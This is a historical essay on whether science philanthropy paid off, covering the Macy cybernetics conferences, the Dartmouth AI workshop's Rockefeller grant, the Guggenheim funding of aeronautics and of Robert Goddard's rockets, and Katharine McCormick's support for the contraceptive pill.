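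McCulloch chaired all ten conferences. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, he began with a core group of 21, including the mathematicians John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener, the anthropologist Margaret Mead, and several psychologists and psychiatrists. Fremont-Smith had planned for up to five guests at a time. Members tended to propose people they knew and agreed with. In a sceptical essay also titled *The Macy Conferences*, Whitaker (2003) argues that this kept the group divided into the same camps throughout. Von Neumann, for example, wanted a geneticist and chose Max Delbrück, one of Weaver's grantees. Delbrück came once and later called the meeting "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". Wiener and von Neumann said their theories would be useful in economics and political science, but nobody from either field attended.

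The group usually met for two days in a New York hotel, where members gave talks and debated them. Fremont-Smith hoped they would develop a common language for all the sciences, but they often repeated the same disputes. At the first conference, the physiologist Ralph Gerard remarked that the brain works more with continuous quantities than with on-off signals. He opened the seventh with the same point, and the group still had no way to settle it. When the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler presented a theory of perception based on continuous fields in the brain, McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts dismissed it as lacking evidence. Köhler's colleague Molly Harrower threatened to resign and later did.

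Neither history gives the cost. Ten conferences of two or three days, with about 25 people at each, come to roughly 500 days of work, or two years of one researcher's time. The foundation got published proceedings for the last five, a circle of acquaintances and a name for the subject. The name came from Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948), which grew out of research funded by the Rockefeller Foundation. When McCulloch summarised the group's agreements after the last conference, he wrote that the most notable was that "we have learned to know one another a bit better". Whitaker finds that, apart from the name and some discussion of information theory, the conferences added little to the ideas of 1942. His verdict carries some weight because he was writing for the American Society for Cybernetics, which had reason to prefer a grander story. But the first five conferences, reputedly the liveliest,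 left almost no record.

### The artificial neuron

The idea from these meetings that matters most today was published in 1943, before they began. McCulloch and Pitts modeled each nerve cell as a switch that fires or stays silent depending on the signals it receives. A cell that fires only when both of its inputs fire computes "and", and one that fires when either does computes "or". Networks of such cells could reproduce the operations of formal logic.

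McCulloch presented the model at the first conference, but von Neumann had borrowed it a year earlier, when he described the logic circuits of a planned computer as "neurons". The conferences mainly exposed the model to criticism. In 1949 von Neumann sent a message claiming that the brain had too few neurons for the model to account for human abilities, and Pitts showed that the calculation was invalid. In 1953 McCulloch described his and Pitts's work on how networks might recognise shapes and musical chords. He reported strong arguments against it and conceded with good humour, and the work looked like a dead end.

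Others had already taken up the general idea. Marvin Minsky wrote his doctoral thesis on neural networks in 1954, and Nathaniel Rochester simulated them on computers at IBM. Both helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, then moved towards programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. *Conjoined Twins*, a history of early AI in Communications of the ACM, reports that researchers cited work on neural networks much less often than symbolic work in the 1970s and 1980s. Today "AI" refers almost exclusively to neural networks, which learn from huge collections of data on computers that nobody at the Macy conferences had. A donor who judged the idea by its results in 1953, or even in 1975, would have abandoned it. The conferences may have helped keep it in circulation, but their counterfactual impact was probably small, because McCulloch and Pitts had already published it and von Neumann was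 already using it.

### Why cybernetics spread but did not last

Macy participants founded research centres, and cybernetics spread across the United States, Europe and South America, according to the University of Illinois Archives. It influenced engineering, management, family therapy and sociology, among other fields. But Umpleby (2008) recounts in *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States* that the few programmes on American campuses usually closed when their founders retired or died. Mead had hoped for research across disciplines in a shared language, but she said in 1968 that "the whole thing fragmented."

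Umpleby, a former president of the American Society for Cybernetics, thinks the researchers never agreed on fundamentals. They formed about four traditions, each with its own questions and methods, which went into computer science, electrical engineering, the study of the brain and the observer, and social science. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, also looks for the cause of the collapse in the theory, whereas most accounts blame outside factors such as lack of funding. Disagreement must have done some harm, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because AI survived even though histories by insiders describe it as a set of techniques that rose and fell in credibility rather than a coherent whole.

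The historian Andrew Pickering, quoted in Penn's *Animo nullius* (2023), blames the decline of cybernetics on a lack of academic posts and degrees. The Macy group could not train students to carry on its work. The best American counterexample is the Biological Computer Laboratory, which Heinz von Foerster, the editor of the Macy proceedings, founded at the University of Illinois in 1958. It was the country's leading centre for cybernetics, and its graduates included Umpleby. But the laboratory depended on von Foerster and on government money, and it closed around the time he retired in 1976. Because no courses passed the ideas on, later researchers reinvented them. Umpleby gives the example of work on complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, whose writers rarely refer to cybernetics.

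Personal quarrels also hurt cybernetics. Wiener broke with McCulloch and Pitts, and attended none of the last three conferences. In the 1970s the American Society for Cybernetics lost control of its journal after a dispute with the publisher, and for a few years it had a rival society. Its membership later fell from several hundred to about one hundred, after it chose to focus on a single version of the subject. Most of this happened after the field had scattered, so the later quarrels look more like symptoms than causes. Wiener's reputation may have mattered earlier. Grace Solomonoff reports in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* that John McCarthy, the workshop's main organiser, avoided the word "cybernetics" partly so that he would not have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

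AI also had far more military money. Until the early 1970s the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, gave nearly all its AI grants to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford. But cybernetics also had government support. In the early 1960s some American officials feared a "cybernetics gap" with the Soviet Union, and a federal grant helped start the society's journal. The Mansfield Amendment, passed in 1969, restricted military research money to work with a military purpose. It cut off funds to von Foerster's laboratory, but AI laboratories survived the same restriction.

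Academic posts and degrees, backed by steady funding, seem to explain the most about why AI fared better than cybernetics. AI researchers helped create computer science departments in the 1960s and then trained students in them. They also had a rough standard that cybernetics lacked, because they could check whether a program had proved a theorem. The military may have backed AI partly because its researchers had working programs to show. If so, the effects of money and standards are hard to separate. Penn's emphasis on institutions also suits his larger argument that corporate and military patronage made AI.

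### The Dartmouth summer

In 1955 McCarthy, then a young mathematician at Dartmouth, wrote *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* with Minsky, Rochester and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They proposed that ten people work for two months, and conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in a summer.

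They asked for $13,500, mainly to cover six academic salaries of $1,200, two student salaries of $700, and travel and rent. The items in their budget add up to $13,000. IBM and Bell Laboratories were to pay their own staff. Weaver told his colleague Robert Morison, who directed Rockefeller's biological and medical research, that he was very doubtful the Foundation should do anything about the request, but he left the decision to Morison.

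Morison also had doubts. He called mathematical theories of the brain "pre-Newtonian" and questioned whether a seminar was the right way to make discoveries in such a field. He urged the organisers to invite psychologists to keep the group from "speculating too wildly on how the brain might work". One of the two he suggested was Hans-Lukas Teuber, an editor of the Macy proceedings, who had found the final conference so empty that he threatened to resign if anyone pressed to publish its proceedings. In a letter of 30 November 1955, quoted by the Rockefeller Archive Center, Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks and called the grant "a modest gamble for exploring a new approach".

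Solomonoff reconstructed the attendance largely from the notes of her husband, Ray. The workshop ran for about eight weeks from mid-June. Ray listed twenty people, but only he, Minsky and McCarthy stayed throughout. Three to eight people came on a typical day, and in the week of 16 July only four attended. The visitors included Shannon, the mathematician John Nash, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written a program that proved theorems in logic. Neither of Morison's psychologists came. Four people on the list, including McCulloch, had attended Macy conferences.

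McCarthy wanted a joint project and on 7 August asked the group about working on chess. Minsky was strongly against it, several others were lukewarm, and nothing came of the idea. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) McCarthy recalled that there was "no real joint work" and no report. Participants already working on AI mostly carried on as before, and those who worked mainly on other problems did not switch to AI. Ray Solomonoff's list of the summer's benefits included "Got idea of how poor most thought in this field is".

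McCarthy gave different explanations for the poor attendance. In one interview he partly blamed Rockefeller for giving far too little money. In his 1987 recollections he blamed the date of the award, because most people had made firm summer plans by December, and he doubted that the group had spent the full $7,500. A larger offer might have persuaded some people to change their plans, but if money was left over, the timing probably reduced attendance more than the funding cut did.

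### What came of it, and when

The most impressive work presented at Dartmouth was done without the grant's support. Newell and Simon had developed the Logic Theorist with Clifford Shaw at RAND, a military-funded think tank with one of the world's largest computing facilities. The program proved 38 theorems from a standard work on the foundations of mathematics.

A few conversations did have traceable results. Minsky suggested that a machine could use diagrams to guide its reasoning in geometry. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter completed a geometry program by 1959. McCarthy adapted Newell, Shaw and Simon's list-processing method, which led to Lisp, long a leading language for AI programming. He also answered a question from Ray Solomonoff about how to predict the next symbol in a sequence. The answer helped Solomonoff develop a general theory of prediction, which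 became a foundation of algorithmic information theory.

The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, credits the $7,500 grant for the Dartmouth workshop with starting "a vast and valuable new area of knowledge". McCarthy called the direct scientific results meagre, but thought the workshop had mattered because it gave the subject a name and a goal. When he and Minsky proposed an AI laboratory at MIT in 1958, Jerome Wiesner received them "enthusiastically rather than with a blank stare". But Wiesner had been a guest at the ninth Macy conference and might have understood the proposal whatever it was called. McCarthy had also chosen the name, so he was not a neutral judge of its value.

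The promised advances took very different lengths of time. Programs that proved theorems or played board games existed by 1956 and improved quickly within narrow limits. Language and common sense took much longer. *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs* (2006), an article in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, quotes James Moor, who organised the fiftieth-anniversary conference, as saying that the pioneers "did some of the hard stuff early" but that some of the easy things remained almost impossible. The article also notes that many of the problems of 1956 still existed. Machines that could translate and write fluent text on almost any subject arrived more than sixty years after the workshop. Self-improvement has taken about seventy years to reach even a limited form, in which AI agents devise better training methods for AI models, as in the 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues.

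The organisers had also misjudged what was holding them back. They wrote that existing computers might be too slow and small for some tasks, but "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". Today's neural networks need vastly more computing power and data than anyone had in 1955. Discussions at Dartmouth could not have supplied either, and the college did not own a computer that could store a program. McCarthy gained regular access to one through an IBM-funded centre at MIT.

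The laboratory McCarthy and Minsky started at MIT had two programmers, a secretary and six graduate students. Less than ten years after the workshop, the MIT group reportedly had an annual budget in the millions of dollars, most of it presumably military. Even $1 million a year would have been 133 times the Dartmouth grant. The Rockefeller Archive Center calls the workshop the high point of the Rockefeller Foundation's support for computing, since military and corporate money soon made the Foundation's money less necessary. By the early 1970s, though, broken promises had made military and government funders reluctant to continue supporting some of the most prominent AI projects.

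### What a meeting is worth

A meeting needs to achieve very little to justify its cost. Suppose the Dartmouth workshop brought the growth of AI research forward by one month. At $1 million a year, a month's research at MIT alone would have cost about $83,000, eleven times the grant. If that research was worth at least its cost, the workshop would have more than paid for itself. But nobody has shown that it saved even a month. The field would probably have appeared at about the same time under another name, because Newell and Simon were already at work and the number of digital computers in the United States rose from 243 in 1955 to 5,400 in 1960.

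The introductions were valuable because they happened before the participants shared departments or journals. They also had diminishing returns. If Whitaker is right that the 1942 meeting had already conveyed the main ideas of cybernetics, the Macy Foundation might have done better to hold two or three conferences and spend the rest on students. The list of problems has also lasted well. The seven topics in the Dartmouth proposal include language, neural networks and self-improvement, all of which are central to AI today. But a list of problems gives researchers no way to choose between answers. The Macy group identified the dispute between continuous and on-off models of the brain in its first two days and was still arguing about it four years later.

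Meetings can also do harm. Popular magazines had presented the Macy group as leading a coming fusion of man and machine, and at the seventh conference Gerard complained of inflated claims for cybernetics. A name can help a small group attract money and exclude its rivals. The early leaders of AI defined their field in a way that excluded much of cybernetics, and military grants then went mainly to a few of their laboratories. Prejudice does not fully explain the decline of neural networks, which were a weak technology at the time, but funding a wider range of grantees might have kept more people working on them.

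Fellowships and research posts do more than conferences for people whose ideas don't fit the prevailing approach. Ray Solomonoff arrived at Dartmouth with an unusual interest in probability and filled 175 pages with notes on how machines might learn from examples. He had no university position, the paper he circulated there did not appear in print until 1957, and most of his colleagues preferred logic. Minsky later said that Solomonoff's work had changed the direction of his own, but few others noticed it. In November 1956 McCarthy sent the paper to Morison at the Foundation, who replied that he was pleased the seminar had progressed far enough for someone to work out some of its ideas so fully. A research post for Solomonoff might have been a better second gamble than another conference.

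## The Guggenheims, aeronautics and Robert Goddard's rockets

From 1930 the Guggenheim family, who had made their money in mining and smelting, paid for most of the high-altitude rocket experiments of Robert Goddard, a physicist at Clark University in Massachusetts. Ray Solomonoff had no such patron at Dartmouth. The family had just closed a much larger fund for aeronautics, which Daniel Guggenheim had set up in 1926 to spend its money quickly, mostly at universities. American aviation flourished, while Goddard's rockets never climbed above about 9,000 feet and few engineers learned much from them. This is a weaker argument for funding institutions over lone inventors than it may seem, because aeronautics was the more mature field. People had been flying aeroplanes for more than twenty years when the fund began, whereas Goddard launched the world's first liquid-fuelled rocket only in March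 1926, for a flight of two and a half seconds.

### A fund with a short life

American civil aviation was small and dangerous in 1925. *Who Was Daniel Guggenheim?*, a tribute from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, reports that by then 31 of the first 40 pilots the Post Office hired in 1919 had died in crashes. Only two universities, MIT and Michigan, offered degrees in aeronautical engineering. That spring Daniel's son Harry, a former Navy pilot, drafted a letter asking rich men to give New York University $500,000 for a school of aeronautics. He showed it to his father, who thought about it overnight and gave the money himself.

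In January 1926 Daniel announced the Daniel Guggenheim Fund for the Promotion of Aeronautics in a letter to Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce. As HistoryNet quotes the letter, he wanted to advance aviation until private enterprise found it "practicable and profitable to 'carry on'", so that it would not need a permanent endowment. He gave the fund $500,000, then $2 million, and another $500,000 in 1929. Press reports in 1929 gave larger totals, with $4 million in *Aviation Is Weaned*, a Commonweal editorial, and nearly $5 million in JTA's *Guggenheim Aviation Fund Ends Work*. The recorded sums come to only $3.5 million, even with the separate gift to New York University.

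According to *The Guggenheim Schools of Aeronautics* (Eberhardt and Komerath, 2009), the fund concentrated on universities that already taught some aeronautics, and often gave them less than they asked for. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) requested $500,000 and got $305,000. Stanford requested $330,000 and got $195,000. The fund made these two grants at the same time so that neither university could use a head start to take the other's students. Deciding on Stanford's grant was awkward because the university's leading propeller researcher was one of the fund's trustees. Michigan received $78,000, MIT $230,000, the University of Washington $290,000 and the Georgia School of Technology $300,000. The six grants totaled about $1.4 million, or 47% of the fund's $3 million.

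Six of the seven Guggenheim schools still had active aeronautics programmes in 2009, and most ranked among the best in the country. The exception was New York University, which had received the largest grant and gave up engineering in 1973. MIT and Michigan were ahead of everyone else before the fund existed, which makes the survival of the six programmes weaker evidence of the fund's effect. Caltech is a better example, because the fund helped it bring Theodore von Kármán, one of the world's leading experts on airflow, from Germany to run its new laboratory. Georgia is also a better example, because it had taught no aeronautics before the grant.

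### The prize and the hooded cockpit

Harry Guggenheim had noticed in accident reports that most crashes began with a stall at low altitude, when an aeroplane flew too slowly for its wings to hold it up. In 1927 the fund offered $100,000 for the safest aircraft, with five further prizes of $10,000. The rules defined safety by measurable tests. An aircraft had to fly level under control at no more than 35 miles an hour, glide without power at 38 or less, and stop within 300 feet after landing over a 35-foot obstacle. It also had to fly steadily in gusty air for five minutes with the pilot's hands off the controls.

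Twenty-seven manufacturers said they would enter, but only fifteen aircraft arrived. Three withdrew, two crashed in preliminary trials and eight failed every qualifying test. An American biplane, the Curtiss Tanager, beat the only other finalist, a British Handley Page, by one point. The competition cost the fund more than $150,000. It showed clearly that slots and flaps, movable parts along the edges of a wing, let an aeroplane fly more slowly without stalling. The historian Richard Hallion, quoted by HistoryNet, thinks its main achievement was setting out the requirements for short-take-off aircraft long before most engineers saw a need for them. A prize suited this problem because the trustees could state what they wanted and leave the method to the entrants.

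The fund took a different approach to fog. A pilot who cannot see the ground soon loses any reliable sense of whether the aircraft is level. The fund set up a laboratory on Long Island and borrowed Jimmy Doolittle, an Army pilot with a doctorate from MIT, to run the tests. Most of the technology he needed already existed or was well advanced elsewhere. Elmer Sperry's company had gyroscopic instruments that showed the aircraft's heading and its tilt against the horizon. Paul Kollsman had an altimeter accurate to within about ten feet, and government engineers had radio beams for navigation. The fund paid to combine these in one aeroplane and improve them over more than a hundred practice flights. On 24 September 1929 Doolittle took off, flew and landed under a hood that hid everything outside the cockpit. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Daniel and Harry Guggenheim*,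 instrument flying became routine within a decade.

The fund also lent money to an airline, Western Air Express, to carry passengers between Los Angeles and San Francisco. (HistoryNet puts the loan at up to $155,000, and AIAA puts it at $180,000.) Most other mail carriers had rejected the idea, and they were right that passengers alone would not pay. The route lost money, but it carried about 5,000 people in its first year without an accident, and 99% of flights ran on time. Pilots relied on a special weather service, which the fund ran for one year at a cost of no more than $27,500. Months before the year ended, the federal Weather Bureau agreed to take over the service, which it later extended across the country.

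### What the closing date changed

In 1926 Daniel promised that the fund would be temporary, but he seems not to have named a closing date. The family chose one in 1929, when Harry was about to leave for Cuba as American ambassador. Time reported that father and son thought another half-million dollars would cover the "final odds & ends". The fund officially closed on 1 February 1930, and Daniel died that September. In his final report, Harry explained that the public had become enthusiastic, the industry could support itself, and the country had research centres as good as any in the world.

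A donor that plans to shut down has reason to prefer grants that need no second payment, and many of the fund's grants were of this kind. The University of Washington got a building on condition that the state equipped it. A professor at MIT had wanted money for engine research, including work on gas turbines, but the university eventually requested and received a building for classrooms and offices. General Motors executives then gave $85,000 for an engine laboratory. The fund's closing date can't fully explain its preference for buildings, because the Rockefeller boards shared that preference in the 1920s and had no plan to shut down. The closing date more clearly influenced the weather service and the airline loan, which each ran for a limited time and were meant to persuade someone else to continue.

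The drawback showed in the fund's last months, when it gave $140,000 to the Library of Congress, $250,000 for an airship institute in Akron, Ohio, and $300,000 to Georgia Tech. Together these grants came to 23% of its $3 million. JTA's *$140,000 Guggenheim Fund to Congress Library* (1929) reported in October that between $200,000 and $300,000 would go to a school in the South, but the trustees did not announce which one until the following year. They had chosen the region and the approximate amount before the recipient. The Georgia Tech grant turned out well. The airship institute got more than MIT had received for its aeronautical laboratory, and passenger airships disappeared within a decade.

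Closing the fund was still workable, mainly because the government was ready to support aviation. A 1925 law had opened the mail routes to private contractors, which gave the first airlines a steady income. In May 1926 the Air Commerce Act required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and maintain air routes. Harry had wanted this. After touring Europe that year, he wrote that commercial aviation could not progress "until the government takes its proper responsibility" (quoted in Schwartz 2021, *The New Frontier of Aviation*). In his final report he said that the field could now develop through "the typically American manner of private business enterprise". The airline loan suggests that his earlier view was more accurate. Western Air Express repaid the loan before the end of 1929, but it did so from its profits on carrying mail, and airline operators had told the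 fund that they could not carry mail profitably without a government subsidy.

Universities could take over the schools because aircraft companies wanted their graduates. The Douglas company was near Caltech, and William Boeing had given the University of Washington a wind tunnel in 1917 in exchange for courses. Weaver left molecular biology for a similar reason, but only after almost twenty years. The Guggenheims announced at the start that others would have to take over, and by late 1929 their departure had been expected for a year.

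It is harder to say how much the Guggenheims sped up aviation. *Aviation Is Weaned* judged that without the fund, air mail would still have grown but passenger service would have barely begun. It also said that without many smaller contributions by others, the Guggenheim millions "might as well have been dumped into the sea". Charles Lindbergh's solo flight across the Atlantic in 1927 must have changed public opinion more than anything the fund did, although the fund paid for his tour of the country afterwards.

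### Goddard in New Mexico

In July 1929 one of Goddard's rockets crashed so loudly that neighbours reported a burning aeroplane, and the state fire marshal told him to test elsewhere. Lindbergh read about it and went to see him. Goddard said that with $25,000 a year he might do in four years what would otherwise take a lifetime. According to Invention & Technology's *The Rocket Man*, around 1925 he had expected to send a rocket hundreds of miles up within a few years and for a few thousand dollars.

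Lindbergh persuaded Daniel Guggenheim to fund Goddard. American Heritage's *God Pity A One-Dream Man* (2025) describes a personal cheque for $25,000 as the first instalment of a proposed $100,000, whereas AIAA describes a two-year commitment. Either way, Goddard had almost four times as much a year as Weaver's average project grant would provide. He stopped teaching, moved to Roswell, New Mexico, and chose his own site, staff and problems. The Depression interrupted the funding in 1932, but the family's foundation resumed it in 1934 and continued until 1942. The Sands Point Preserve Conservancy, which looks after the family's former estate, puts the Guggenheim total at $183,500, about 6% of what the aeronautics fund had spent.

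Goddard was already secretive. In 1919 he had published a careful theory of rocket flight that mentioned sending flash powder to the Moon, and newspapers mocked him. In 1922 he was alarmed when the German rocket theorist Hermann Oberth asked him to share his research. His assistants signed pledges of secrecy, and he kept his 1926 rocket flight from the public for ten years. Lindbergh urged him to publish, and in 1936 he did, but the report gave no engineering details, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Robert Goddard Was the Father of American Rocketry*. He put those details in private reports to Lindbergh and the Guggenheim foundation. The patrons apparently never made publication a condition of their funding.

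He also made failures hard to learn from by changing several parts of a rocket between tests. After a rocket exploded in 1931, he reduced the flow of petrol, altered the combustion chamber and its cooling, changed the fuel tank, modified the parachute release and shortened the whole rocket by more than two feet. If the next one had flown well, he could not have known which change had helped. J. D. Hunley, a NASA historian, criticises him for this habit, when standard practice was to go step by step. A colleague with the standing to object might have stopped him, but Goddard employed only a few technicians and refused to take on collaborators.

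Lindbergh raised a different worry in a letter to Harry Guggenheim. Goddard, he wrote, tended to "underemphasize the importance of actual rocket flights", and only a specialist could judge such technical work without them. The complaint is fair from a patron who cannot assess the engineering. When Lindbergh and Guggenheim visited Roswell in 1935, the combustion chamber burned through and the rocket never left its tower. Lindbergh wrote afterwards that success was only a matter of time, and the foundation kept funding Goddard.

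Goddard flew a gyroscopically steered rocket in 1932 and later one that went faster than sound, and he built light turbine-driven pumps to feed the engine. But his highest flight, in 1937, reached at most 1.7 miles, and his most powerful engine produced 985 pounds of thrust. By 1941 the German army had a test rocket with 3,305 pounds of thrust that climbed 7.5 miles. The engine of its V-2 missile eventually produced about 55,000 pounds. Wernher von Braun, who directed the German engineering, said Goddard had been "ahead of us all" until 1936, but Smithsonian magazine dates the German lead to 1934.

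### The students at Caltech

In 1936 Frank Malina, a graduate student at the Caltech laboratory that the fund had built, started a rocket group with John Parsons, a self-taught chemist, and Edward Forman, a mechanic, neither of whom belonged to the university. Clark Millikan, a senior member of the laboratory, doubted that rockets had a future and suggested that Malina take a job in the aircraft industry. Von Kármán let the group go ahead but could not find money for it.

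In *The Rocket Pioneers*, Malina (1986) recalls that his group decided to build no rockets until they had an engine good enough to put in one. They studied the theory and measured the thrust of engines fixed to the ground. Parsons and Forman found this dull and fired small powder rockets anyway. Malina thought inventors often felt pressed to give demonstrations before the technology was ready, and that the failures made it harder to find support. Lindbergh's advice to Goddard could have had that effect.

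Malina visited Roswell in September 1936. Goddard received him kindly and showed him the launching tower and workshop, but didn't let him see any part of the rocket. Malina left thinking that Goddard regarded other rocket researchers as intruders. The Caltech group ran its first motor that October, and by January had one that burned for 44 seconds. After Malina gave a seminar on the results, an assistant in the astrophysics laboratory offered the group $1,000, its only outside money in its first three years. If Goddard's first two years cost $25,000 each, the Guggenheims paid him an average of about $17,000 a year after 1934. Over the Caltech group's first three years, that comes to roughly fifty times the $1,000 it received. The Guggenheims' aeronautics fund couldn't help the students in its own laboratory because it had closed six years before the group began.

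The breakthrough came from the Army Air Corps, which wanted rockets to help heavily loaded aircraft take off. In December 1938 von Kármán, the physicist Robert Millikan and Max Mason, who had hired Weaver at the Rockefeller Foundation before moving to Caltech, sent Malina to Washington to advise the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy provided $1,000 for a research plan, and a government contract followed. The group achieved its first rocket-assisted take-off in August 1941. Von Kármán and Malina later founded the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which in 1945 launched the first American rocket to go into regular use for high-altitude research, the purpose Goddard had intended for his own rockets.

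### Institutions or timing

The aeronautics fund and the Goddard grants make a poor comparison because they differed in both field and way of working. Goddard and Malina's group at Caltech, however, worked on the same problem in the same years, so the stage of the field cannot fully explain their different results. Malina's group had far less money, but it had access to a laboratory, fellow students who could do the mathematics, and a director whom generals consulted. Von Kármán later wrote of Goddard that "he is on a branch that died", and blamed his refusal to listen to other qualified people. Von Kármán and Malina were Goddard's rivals, with a company and a reputation to defend, but NASA's *Robert Goddard's Enigmatic Path toward Space* (2026) reaches a similar judgment, that isolation "almost certainly limited his impact".

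The German engineers also worked in secret, so secrecy from outsiders alone can't have been fatal. But they could share results with hundreds of colleagues, and an army paid for the work. After the war, more than a hundred of them moved to the United States and brought their knowledge with them. Much of what Goddard knew stayed in notebooks and private reports.

Caltech's success also depended on one professor and on timing, not just on its being an institution. The Guggenheims had funded seven schools of aeronautics, and none of the other six had a rocket research centre before 1940. Students at most of them would probably have heard the same advice Millikan gave. The Caltech group survived because one unusually independent professor said yes, and even he thought it wise to drop the word "rocket" from official papers. The group also built its first working engines just as the military found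 a use for them. As late as October 1938, a senior Army ordnance officer told the group that rockets had little military value. If the Air Corps had agreed with him, the students might have taken those jobs in the aircraft industry.

Goddard had also tried military work, but either twenty years too early or in the wrong place. He demonstrated a light rocket launcher to the Army days before the armistice of 1918, and the Army then lost interest. In 1942 he went to work for the Navy on assisted take-off, and that September one of his units burned the tail off a flying boat. The Caltech group's liquid-fuelled engines didn't fly in a similar aircraft until 1943, so he was not obviously behind on that problem. The early stage of the field and the lack of a customer explain much of why everyone's rockets flew so low in the 1930s. But other Americans also had to rediscover what Goddard already knew,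 and that seems mainly due to his isolation.

The best case for the Goddard grants starts with how few alternatives a donor had in 1930. No American university had a rocket group. Goddard had published the theory and flown the only liquid-fuelled rockets in the country, and the whole programme cost less than Stanford's aeronautical laboratory. Of his 48 flight tests, 38 produced flights, including all of the last 26. American Heritage says that more than 200 of his patents count as prior art, meaning that later designers cannot patent the same inventions. In 1960 NASA paid $1 million to settle a patent claim by his widow and the Guggenheim foundation, more than five times what the Guggenheims had spent on his work, without adjusting for inflation.

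The patents show that he was often right and first, but not that other engineers learned from him, since an engineer can infringe a patent without having read it. His widow, Esther, also organised and filed many of them after his death in 1945, too late to help anyone in the 1930s. The grants were a reasonable bet, but the Guggenheims could have made them conditional on a full technical report every year, open to other engineers, and perhaps offered to pay for a second physicist. Goddard might have refused, and in 1930 they had nobody else to fund. By 1936 they could have funded Malina's group at Caltech, where $1,000 a year would have made a big difference. The foundation set up a jet propulsion centre there in 1949. Its first director was Hsue-shen Tsien, the Robert H. Goddard Professor, who had worked unpaid in Malina's group as a student.

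## Katharine McCormick and the contraceptive pill

Katharine McCormick watched her grantee far more closely than the Guggenheims watched Goddard, and she was better equipped to judge the work. She had a biology degree from MIT and a fortune from the family behind International Harvester, and she wanted a contraceptive pill as easy to take as an aspirin. In 1953 she began paying Gregory Pincus, an expert on reproduction in mammals, to develop one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the pill in 1960, before researchers knew how dangerous it was. Governments, drug companies and most foundations had avoided the subject, but development took only seven years, largely because the chemistry was already well developed.

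### Sanger's introduction and McCormick's money

Margaret Sanger, who had led the American birth-control movement since 1914, had wanted a biological contraceptive for twenty years. According to American Heritage's *The Story Of The Pill* (2024), she went to the Soviet Union in 1934 to meet a scientist who had injected thirty women with a "spermatoxin" and reported protecting 22 of them from pregnancy for long periods, but the authorities had already stopped his work. Sanger met Pincus in the winter of 1950. Harvard had let him go in the 1930s after newspapers sensationalized his experiments with rabbit eggs, and his friend Hudson Hoagland had brought him to Clark University. In 1944 they founded the Worcester Foundation for Experimental Biology. According to Salon (2014), the foundation was so poor at first that Pincus cleaned his own animal cages.

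American Heritage dates a meeting between McCormick, Sanger and Pincus to early 1951, but PBS's *Katharine Dexter McCormick (1875-1967)* dates McCormick's visit to the laboratory, and her first cheque, to 8 June 1953. The later date is more likely because her husband died in 1947 and she took about five years to settle his estate. O&G Magazine's *Making headlines* also reports that Planned Parenthood, which grew out of Sanger's movement, paid for Pincus's first experiments.

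When McCormick asked Pincus how much he needed, he said $125,000, a figure he later told his wife had come "off the top of my head". McCormick gave him $40,000 at once and promised the other $85,000. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Spawning Birth Control* puts her later support at $150,000 to $180,000 a year and the total at more than $2 million. At that rate, she would have spent roughly $1 million to $1.2 million by the pill's approval in 1960, or eight to ten times Pincus's guess. She presumably gave most of the rest between then and her death in 1967.

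McCormick may have provided nearly all the cash for Pincus's contraceptive research after 1953, but others also contributed to the pill's development. Philanthropy Roundtable omits them when it calls her the "sole and entire funder", as does PBS when it says she provided almost every dollar. The drug company G. D. Searle developed the compound, supplied the pills free and prepared the application to the FDA. Another donor, Clarence Gamble, paid for a second trial in Puerto Rico. Of the 897 women in the trial data that Searle submitted, only 364, or 41%, came from the group that Pincus helped lead. The Worcester Foundation also had other income. Its annual budget had grown from $100,000 to about $4 million within a dozen years, by which time McCormick's grant was only about 4% of it. Nobody seems to have added up what the others spent, and there is no reliable figure for her share of the total.

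### An impatient donor

Sanger first advised McCormick to spread her money over several universities. McCormick refused because she wanted a product and doubted that academics would deliver one quickly. She was 77 when she wrote the first cheque and was determined to see an oral contraceptive in her lifetime. She moved east from California to follow the work and constantly pressed the researchers to speed up the trials.

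McCormick paid quickly and regularly. In a letter to American Heritage (1993), a lawyer who had worked at her bank recalled that his job was to make sure her money reached Worcester every month. Pincus did not have to wait for a committee when the work moved from animal tests to human trials. In October 1955 she paid for him and his colleague Min-Chueh Chang to present their results at a birth-control conference in Tokyo. John Rock, the Harvard gynaecologist who ran their tests on women, refused to go because he thought the results were still inconclusive. Chang told the delegates that scientists knew so little about reproduction that they could only proceed in a "hit or miss" fashion, but Pincus said the goal would "undoubtedly be attained".

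McCormick was sometimes impatient without good reason. She called the FDA's first review of the drug "slow as molasses", although officials finished it within the sixty days the law allowed.

### Thirty years of hormones

In the early 1950s, thirty states still had laws restricting the sale or use of contraceptives. Religious opposition prevented public funding, and Searle's publicity staff warned that a contraceptive could ruin the firm's reputation. *May 9, 1960*, in the ABA Journal, reports that Searle sent Pincus its hormone in unmarked containers. The methods for testing such a drug on healthy women were also weak. Hormone researchers, by contrast, agreed on their field's problems and had standard experiments.

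In 1921 the Austrian physiologist Ludwig Haberlandt transplanted ovaries from pregnant animals into others, which became temporarily sterile. He suggested that an ovarian extract might have the same effect in women. In 1928 George Corner and Willard Allen identified progesterone, the hormone that sustains pregnancy and prevents ovulation, the release of an egg, during it. By 1937 a team in Pennsylvania had shown that injected progesterone stopped rabbits from ovulating. Chang's first experiment for Pincus, in April 1951, repeated the Pennsylvania team's work.

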